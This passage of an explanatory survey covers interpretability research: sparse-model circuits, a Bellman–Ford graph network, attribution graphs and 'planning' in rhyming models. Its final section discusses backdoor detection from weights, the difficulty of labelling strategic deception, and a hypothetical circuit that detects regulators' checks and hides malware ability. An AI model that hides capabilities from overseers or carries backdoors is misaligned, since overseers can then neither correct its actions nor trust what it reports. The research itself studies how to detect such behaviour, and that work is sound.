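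The researchers didn't prove that the circuit is minimal in any of the four senses. The pruning algorithm often leaves in nodes that hardly matter, and they removed these by hand. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day.

### Predicting errors from a circuit

Another of these circuits determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

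If this is right, the model should be easy to fool. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. A flat list of 20 tokens has one open bracket and an average of 0.05, while a nested list of the same length has two and an average of 0.10. But a nested list of 40 tokens also averages 0.05, so the model should wrongly classify it as flat. Unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list should make the model wrongly classify the list as nested.

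Both tricks worked on the whole, unpruned model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high sufficiency score, because researchers used the circuit to work out which mistakes to look for. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, by contrast, did not account for most of that model's mistakes.

### Bellman–Ford in ten edges

The bracket circuit's algorithm came as a surprise, but in *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) the researchers knew in advance which algorithm to expect. They trained a graph neural network to find shortest paths, a problem that the Bellman–Ford algorithm solves. The network's input is a graph, which we can picture as a map of towns joined by roads.

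The algorithm starts with a distance of 0 for the source town and a very large number for every other town. In each round, every town v updates its distance:

new distance of v = minimum over neighbours u of (distance of u + length of the road from u to v).

Each town also counts as its own neighbour, at a distance of 0, so it can keep its old value. Suppose the road from S to A has length 4, the road from S to B has length 1, and the road from B to A has length 2:

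| | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the second round, A finds that going through B takes 1 + 2 = 3, which is shorter than the direct road.

The network has two layers, one for each round, and both take the minimum over neighbours by design. The network only has to learn to add the road length to the neighbour's distance and pass on the result. During training, He and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

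Earlier theory had predicted that the best such network would use ten weights, and He and colleagues found a circuit with ten of the network's 18,240 edges. Each round uses five of these edges. Two bring the distance and the road length to a neuron that adds them, and the other three carry the sum through the remaining steps.

The network was trained on maps with at most six towns. On 300 test maps with up to 200 towns, the circuit's relative error was 0.0545, slightly better than the whole network's 0.0578, so the circuit is sufficient well beyond the training data. It is also necessary in the whole network, whose error rose to about 21,871 without it.

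MINAR adapts attribution patching to graph networks and builds the circuit out of complete paths from input to output. Ranking edges by the size of their weights, without looking at the network's behaviour, found the same ten edges. Training had already made the circuit easy to find without a sophisticated search. Training from four other random starts produced circuits that used different neurons but worked in the same way.

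As with the networks compiled from written programs, the right answer was known here, but this network learned its circuit in training. Its design still supplied half the algorithm. He and colleagues trained a less sparse network on seven graph algorithms at once. Its circuits contained hundreds or thousands of edges, and the researchers didn't reduce any of them to a step-by-step account like the one for Bellman–Ford.

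### Edges that disappear late in training

The whole network did well on the test maps after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final ten edges didn't work by themselves until about 3,000. The smallest sufficient circuit that He and colleagues found shrank from 73 edges at 1,000 passes to 31 at 2,000, and then to ten, while the network's test performance hardly changed.

Other researchers have seen networks memorise examples and later discard the circuits used to do so. He and colleagues argue that this case is different, because the extra edges were a working part of the shortest-path circuit until the penalty made them unnecessary.

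In an earlier version of the experiment, towns were not their own neighbours, so the network had to learn to compare a town's old distance with the best new one. It used the identity

min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b).

With a = 5 and b = 3, this gives 5 − 2 = 3. The circuit still had 20 edges after 10,000 passes and didn't reach its final size of 17 until about 18,000. Researchers who stop training once a network performs well may therefore find a larger circuit than they would have found after more training.

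### A shortcut for reachability

He and colleagues also trained one network on two tasks, finding shortest paths and deciding whether a town can be reached from the source within two steps. A standard algorithm for the second task is breadth-first search, which marks the source, then its neighbours, then their neighbours. The network received a separate input for this task, with a 1 at the source and a 0 everywhere else.

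It got every reachability question in the test set right, but it hadn't learned breadth-first search. The circuit for both tasks had 11 edges and was almost identical to the Bellman–Ford circuit. The reachability output was

−0.2927 × h + 2.6463,

where h is the neuron that holds the shortest distance. This is positive when h is below about 9.04, so the network calls a town reachable if its distance is small enough. The rule works because unreachable towns keep their very large starting distance. It should fail on a map with long enough roads, where a town can be both reachable and far away.

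The circuit alone answered 98.3 per cent of reachability questions correctly. Removing it lowered the network's accuracy to 82.0 per cent, the same as calling every town reachable. This is a good case for looking inside a network, since a large test set with much bigger maps than those in training had not revealed the shortcut.

### Circuits that the pruning invents

Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' work using small models trained on simple stories. The resulting circuits looked just as interpretable, but many of them did not match what the model was doing.

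One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun for the first person named. The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The model itself didn't use this rule, since it still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits relied on the second name and gave the right pronoun a probability near 0 when both names had the same gender.

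Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "she" and "he". In other circuits, the remaining nodes had changed their role. One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

This can happen because pruning selects what to remove as well as what to keep. A commenter on the post, who had seen similar results in related work, suggests that a search can find removals whose effects cancel in just the way the task requires. As a remedy, the commenter proposes letting an adversary restore any removed nodes to make the circuit fail. This resembles the requirement that a prime implicant keep the prediction the same whatever else we restore.

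Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault and doesn't reject sparse training. The experiments also used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with it, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. The evidence for the quotation-mark and bracket circuits goes beyond a low loss after pruning, since Gao and colleagues also tested them in the unpruned model. But their circuits also fall short of stricter standards. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random text, instead of averages, made it much harder to find circuits that passed.

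### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

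Limiting how many neurons are active may be more efficient than limiting how many weights a model has. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small story-writing model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once. It needed MLPs eight times as wide as a dense model's to reach the same loss. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons recovered 95 per cent of the probability the model gave its chosen word, and the median was 12. But each circuit explains only a single prompt, which is much easier than covering a whole task, and the search removed only MLP neurons.

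### From sparse models back to dense ones

If the most capable models will always be dense, sparse models are useful mainly for understanding dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them. A bridge before each attention layer and each MLP translates the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's and back. During training, some forward passes start in one model and finish in the other through a bridge, and the final prediction has to match the dense model's.

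They then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They worked out how the sparse model's classifier channel would have to change to signal a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

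This shows that the dense model carries information about the quotation mark in a place that the sparse model helped to find. It doesn't show that the dense model processes the information through the same few steps as the sparse model. The sparse model was also trained to imitate the dense one, so the result provides little evidence about sparse models trained separately.

Later comparisons suggest that the match is only partial. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made GPT-2's attention sparse after ordinary training, and found that 40 to 50 per cent of the resulting circuits overlapped with the dense model's. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The connections in the two models' circuits overlapped little,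 sometimes hardly more than would be expected by chance. The attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but this was largely because many heads had tied scores and the method always broke ties in the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

It may be better to start from the dense model's own weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and can serve as a node in a circuit. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with such products and then fine-tuned the non-zero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start, and the fine-tuning used less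 than 1 per cent as much text as that training.

The two approaches gave similar circuits on the greater-than task and one other. On the indirect-object task and a task about Python documentation, removing the circuit from the sparse-trained model either barely hurt performance or improved it, so those circuits weren't necessary in the whole network. Both models kept about a third of their weights, so this comparison doesn't test Gao and colleagues' much sparser models. The fine-tuned replacement also differs somewhat from GPT-2.

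Some tasks may not require a network specially trained to have small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether an ordinary dense language model matches a verb to its subject.

### Small but not fully understood

Even the cleanest sparse circuits aren't isolated from the rest of the model. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the general text. The bracket circuit looks simple partly because Gao and colleagues left out 59 components, with 1,217 edges, and rescaled two values to make up for redundant parts they had removed.

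Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a sparse model we can explain without choosing a task first. They removed one MLP weight at a time, recorded where in the text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

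| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85 per cent of the non-zero weights tested in the best model still have no reliable rule. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

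Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) point out in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* that researchers also have no shared formal way to write down what a circuit computes, so they can't easily tell whether two circuits are evidence for the same mechanism. The Bellman–Ford algorithm avoids this problem because it already has a precise description. Most language model behaviours have none, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture.

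## Calling a circuit "planning": Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhymes

Planning is another behaviour with no precise description to check a circuit against. Researchers at Anthropic nevertheless used the word in March 2025 to describe what they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, when it wrote rhyming couplets. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to rhymes and several other behaviours.

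### A stand-in model made of features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes circuits of neurons hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of imitation that Goodfire used on the greater-than task. Each of its features reads the model's internal values at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

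Ameisen and colleagues call the language model with its MLPs swapped for these features the *replacement model*. It is a rough copy of the original. For Haiku, the features' reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was very confident.

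To study a single prompt, they build a closer copy, the *local replacement model*. They run the original on the prompt, and wherever the features miss part of an MLP's output, they add the missing part as a fixed error term. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features supply 8, the error term is 2. They also freeze how much each token attends to the others and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers.

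With these values frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. All the edges into a feature add up to the input that determines its activation. An *attribution graph* shows these edges for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely next tokens.

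Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and convert the edges into each node to shares that add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + …,

where A² covers routes of two steps, A³ routes of three, and so on. Suppose one feature supplies half of the input to the word "rabbit", and an earlier feature supplies 60 per cent of that feature's input. By this route, the earlier feature has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on the word. Pruning keeps the nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which usually leaves about a tenth of them. The cut-off is arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues say. For one prompt about an acronym, a cut-off of 80 per cent left 55 nodes and one of 95 per cent left 236.

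### Sufficient for which model?

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on its prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features explain anything. If the features in the example supplied 0 instead of 8, the error term would be 10 and the output would still match. Matching the original's output is a real test for the replacement model without error terms, which failed it on half of the prompts in the 18-layer model.

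The evidence that pruned graphs are sufficient is weaker than it is for the circuits in earlier sections. Ameisen and colleagues score the graphs by shares of influence, rather than by ablating everything else and running what remains. They deliberately don't measure the sufficiency of the simplified diagrams they publish, because these omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. The rhyme circuit is therefore a hypothesis about some of the steps in the original model, not a minimal sufficient circuit of either model.

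To test such hypotheses, the researchers change features' contributions inside the original model. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But when they perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way, the two models' responses were similar one layer later and diverged over the following layers.

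Some of these tests are also easier to pass than others. With attention frozen, an edge's direct effect is almost certain to appear in the experiment, because the researchers calculated the edge from the same weights. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trust changes in the words the model writes most.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The main prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation, in which the model writes most of the line and settles on a rhyme at the last word. When they traced the word "rabbit" backwards, however, the graph led to the line break before the second line:

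1. Features at "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "it" or "eet".
2. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features feed others that promote the word itself.

To test this, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

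Lindsey and colleagues also traced the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features led to it through features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which ends with the other candidate, "habit", and has no comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, with "green" injected after a first line about clouds and rain, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

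The 70 per cent figure is the best evidence that the effect isn't limited to one couplet. But it concerns words that the researchers inserted, and they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacks features for the other words or the model doesn't always work this way. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

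### Naming the features

Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and checking which tokens it promotes and which features it connects to. They also group features with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the names to suit the results, though the names could still have been wrong from the start.

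Ameisen and colleagues report such a mistake from their work on addition. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Based on examples in ordinary text, they had thought it detected any sum ending in 5. Both labels fit those examples, but a feature that detected any sum ending in 5 would also respond to 7 + 8. They settled the question by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The same check isn't possible for poems, because nobody can list them all.

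A label can also be too general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found none.

"Planned word" describes what the researchers think a feature in the rhyme circuit does at the line break. The feature seems more ordinary than that. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

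We could therefore describe the same graph, with every node and edge unchanged, without mentioning plans. The sound of "grab it" activates a rabbit feature early, which then makes rabbit-related text more likely, including comparisons with animals and finally the word "rabbit". The small XOR networks had the same problem, since a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal component that carries it, from its *content*, which is what it represents. The interventions identify a vehicle and some of its effects, but they don't settle whether its content is "rabbit" or "this line will end with 'rabbit'". Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true description, and would judge a description by how well it supports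 understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, "planning" is worth using if it leads to correct predictions that "early rabbit signal" does not.

### What the word implies

Lindsey and colleagues say the example has the signatures of planning, because the model considers several alternatives and works backwards from a goal. This description implies that the model represents a goal, compares ways of reaching it, and chooses earlier steps to suit it.

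The effect on earlier steps has the most support. Features at the line break changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, and the new lines were usually grammatical with their new endings. An early rabbit signal could explain some of this, since it would favour rabbit-related words anywhere in the line, but it explains less well why the injected word so often came at the end.

There is weaker evidence that the model compares candidate words. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and suppressing one led the model to use the other, so it had a fallback. But a language model always has several candidates for the next word. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small gives dozens of years some probability, and no one calls those years plans. To show a comparison, researchers would have to find a step that evaluates how well each word would work as an ending and strengthens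 the better one. The published interventions don't isolate such a step.

The couplet is supposed to rhyme, and the planned word is only a means to that end. If the model checked its plan against this goal, we might expect it to reject a word that doesn't fit. Yet in the published examples, when the "green" feature was artificially activated, the model ended lines with "green" after first lines ending in "light", "fall", "delight" and "Claude". This shows that the feature can determine the ending whether or not it rhymes, but it is weak evidence against a check, because a strong artificial signal could override one.

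### Do the words on the way prepare the rhyme?

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) objects that the evidence from Haiku consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce. Several groups have since looked for planning in open models. Their definitions of planning require an early representation that affects both a later word and the words leading up to it. None requires the model to compare alternatives, so a positive result leaves that part of Lindsey and colleagues' claim untested.

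In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce that word (*forward planning*) and also to produce a context in which the word fits (*backward planning*). Being able to read the future word from the model's internal values is not enough. They give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A simple classifier could probably predict its later outputs from those values, but counting needs no plan.

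Hanna and Ameisen found both in a very short task. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" before the noun. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models they tested always chose "a". The larger models had features for "accountant" at the end of the prompt. Ablating these features made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activation by five corrected many failures. The effect was much weaker when they froze all other features, so the noun features work partly through later features that determine the article. Like the features in Haiku, the noun features seem to represent the word in general, not just in planning.

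Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. They then removed the last word of each second line and had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often whether the rest of the line came from the steered run or the original one, so the changes that steering made to the earlier words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. In most of the circuits they examined, the model seemed to detect that the line was about to end and only then retrieve the rhyme from the line above.

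Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3. They averaged the internal values for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's values at a single token. This steering changed the rhyme in all the models. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and let the model fill in the missing word without steering. In every model, the word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance. If the model had been steered while writing the line, it filled in the new rhyme about as often as it filled in the original rhyme for unsteered lines.

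The two tests may disagree because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model filled in the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line. In the test by Maar and colleagues, only the rest of the line can contribute. But their test could also pick up a shared topic. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may lead to "light" even if the model never prepared a rhyme.

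In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They count a feature as planning if it promotes a later word and if suppressing it early removes that word, changes the next word, and changes at least one word in between. No feature met these criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation. A good rhyme is therefore not evidence that a model planned it.

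The same model did pass on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. An early feature promoted the "1". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma that introduces the sorting rule, and the "1" never appeared. They classify a case as "can't say" if the later word is already in the prompt or if suppression produces nonsense.

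### Where the rhyme is stored

In Haiku, the interventions worked only at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether this holds for three families of open models in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest model of each family, simple classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from the values at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those values with values from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of samples. The effect was close to zero in the Qwen3 models and in Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In those models, replacing the values at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme.

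Whether "planning" is the right label depends partly on where in the text the effect occurs. If the first line ends in "fright", a model can look back at that word when it produces the rhyme, as we would expect if it were improvising. An effect at the line break is better evidence of preparation, although the model could be storing only a copy of the sound there. Haiku's features for whole words are stronger evidence because they represent more than the sound.

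Attribution graphs can't explain how later words get this information, because they take attention as given. Experiments on open models partly explain this. Ma and Rui found five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching this route produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of samples, which was 90 per cent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that read from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. In four couplets, patching these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the choice of the next words.

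Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B normally reads the rhyme from the line break, or whether values there affect the rhyme only when researchers insert them. For Haiku, the suppression experiments are better evidence on this question than the injections, because they act on features that were already active. But Lindsey and colleagues usually had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation to get clear effects, which adds an opposite signal as well as removing the original one.

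## Whether deception can belong to part of a network

Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit first and called it "planning" afterwards. If we suspect that a network is deceptive, we would like to start from that property instead and look for the smallest part of the network that has it. Jin and colleagues could search molecules this way only because they had a predictor that could score any fragment for toxicity. To do the same for deception, we would need a function d that scores any subnetwork S for deception. We could then delete nodes or edges step by step, as the tree search deletes bonds and rings, and keep the smallest subnetwork for which d(S) stays above a threshold.

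One way to get such a score, which circuit researchers already know how to do, is to run S and examine its outputs, for example by counting how often it answers falsely. But the search would then return a part that is sufficient for false answers, which a model can also give because it is mistaken or writing fiction. The alternative is to determine the property from the weights of S, without relying on any particular set of questions.

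### Networks that read weights

A metanetwork is a neural network whose input is another network's weights. The simplest design would take the weights as one long list, but the same network can have many lists. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes

3 × max(0, x) + 5 × max(0, −x).

If we list each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight, we get (1, 3, −1, 5). Swapping the two neurons changes the list to (−1, 5, 1, 3) but leaves every output the same. A metanetwork that works with lists has to learn that both describe the same function.

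In *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) avoid this by turning the network into a graph, much as Jin and colleagues did with molecules. Neurons become nodes, and each weight becomes a number attached to an edge. In each of several rounds, a graph neural network, called the metanetwork, updates every node's values using its neighbours and the edges that lead to them, and every edge's values using the nodes at its two ends. After the last round, the metanetwork combines all the edge values to predict a property of the whole network. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the prediction, because the nodes of a graph have no order.

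These graphs are large. The graph for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, has 10,125 nodes and 1.4 million edges. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, therefore process the full graph only briefly, then merge all the neurons of each layer into one node. This leaves 43 nodes and 50 edges, and most of the processing happens on this smaller graph. Their metanetworks predict an image classifier's accuracy and its robustness to corrupted pictures without running the classifier. They have tried this on networks with tens of millions of weights and say the method would need further improvements to handle models with billions.

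They also predict a property that sounds closer to deception, namely whether someone has planted a backdoor. A backdoored classifier works normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 backdoored copies of ResNet-18 with each of three attacks and tested how well several methods could tell them from clean copies. The table shows the AUROC:

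| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of each layer's weights | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Metanetwork on the full graph only | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Best hierarchical metanetwork | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The hierarchical metanetwork is almost perfect, but summary statistics of each layer (top row) did nearly as well. These attacks therefore change the weights broadly enough to show up in a summary that contains no circuit. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also describes backdoors as changing a network's weights both locally and globally. It is therefore possible to detect tampering from a network's weights without identifying which part carries out the backdoor.

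To extract a rationale from such a detector, we would delete parts of a backdoored network until only a small piece remained that the detector still scored as backdoored. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues only classify the network as a whole. *Weight Oracles* (2026) uses a language model to read the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights. It also sets each type of weight matrix to zero and measures how much worse detection gets. This shows which matrices the detector relies on, but it doesn't show that any of them would be enough, and a whole type of matrix is a coarse unit. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that PEFTGuard, a detector for the small add-on modules used to fine-tune language models, gives visual explanations of its findings. A picture of what influenced a detector doesn't identify a minimal sufficient part, and it is unclear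 whether anyone has extracted such a part from a network that reads weights.

Applying these detectors to a subnetwork would raise the same problem we met with molecules. The detectors were trained on complete networks, and a subnetwork with 99 per cent of its weights set to zero resembles none of them. Its layer statistics would look abnormal whether or not it contained the backdoor. Detectors can also fail on whole networks of an unfamiliar kind. One version of the detector in *Weight Oracles* scored 0.974 on backdoors that work through the attention layer's value and output matrices, but 0.496, no better than guessing, on a stealthier type that works through other routes.

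Researchers know which networks have backdoors because they planted the backdoors themselves. A metanetwork that detects deception would need a similar collection of networks known to be deceptive or honest.

### Who counts as a deceiver

Such examples are hard to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has a set of examples that we can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. By strategic deception they mean systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome.

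Much misleading behaviour isn't strategic. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. To tell a bluff from a reflex, we have to see what happens when the circumstances change. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, a learned habit is the more likely explanation.

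Planted examples raise the same doubt. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything, though it would be easy to label it deceptive. Its internal workings may have little in common with those of a model that deceives on purpose, so a detector that finds every model of one kind could miss the other.

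Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which the benchmark would count as dishonest. But it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, and a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. These answers don't show whether Gemini treated the scene as fiction at the time, because the question draws attention to how artificial the prompt is.

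A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it said that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. By contrast, it almost always dropped its MASK roles when told that it could stop role-playing. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, then its answer was a mistake, not a lie.

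Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find that each helps only partly. We could look for statements that the model knows to be false, but "knows" is again a claim about belief. We could use cases where the model writes out its intention to deceive. Those labels are much clearer, but a detector tested only on them might be detecting the written intention, and later models may deceive without writing anything down. We could train a false belief into a model, but we would still have to check that the training had worked. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act as agents. If a model says one thing and then acts in a way that makes sense only if it believes the opposite, that is better evidence than two conflicting statements.

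### Why a deceptive network might have no deceptive part

Even if researchers solved the labelling problem and trained an accurate predictor, it would score whole networks. Its score for part of a network might still mean little, for several reasons.

Whether a statement is deceptive depends on its audience and situation. When an actor playing a guard says on stage that the documents are safe, nobody in the theatre is misled, but a real guard who says it to an inspector may be lying. A language model could produce this sentence in a story and in a report through the same circuit, so the circuit alone doesn't determine whether the sentence is deceptive. Toxicity also depends on more than the molecule. The theobromine in chocolate can poison a dog at a dose per kilogram that is harmless to a person. Chemists deal with this by specifying the test. Khasanova and Tetko's labels, for example, recorded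 mutations in bacteria. We could likewise define d for one audience in one situation, but the scores might not carry over to any other.

Whether we should object to concealment also depends on the situation. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that researchers might call deceptive. One detects regulators' checks and hides the model's ability to produce malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. A third withholds diagnostic information from a user who reports sharp chest pain and difficulty breathing, and directs the user to emergency care instead. A predictor of concealment would flag all three, but Williams and colleagues would remove only the first.

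A property can also belong to a whole and to none of its parts. For example, a block of ice has a melting point, but a single water molecule does not. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accuse many neuroscientists of overlooking this when they write that the brain, or some region of it, thinks or decides. Bennett and Hacker hold that people think, and that it makes no sense to say that a brain does. They call the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

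Part of this objection can be tested. If a network deceives only when nearly all its components work together, its smallest sufficient circuit will be nearly the whole network, and a good search would show this. The rest of the objection is about meaning, which no search can settle. Even if a hundred neurons were enough to produce a misleading sentence, someone who agrees with Bennett and Hacker would deny that those neurons can intend to mislead anyone.

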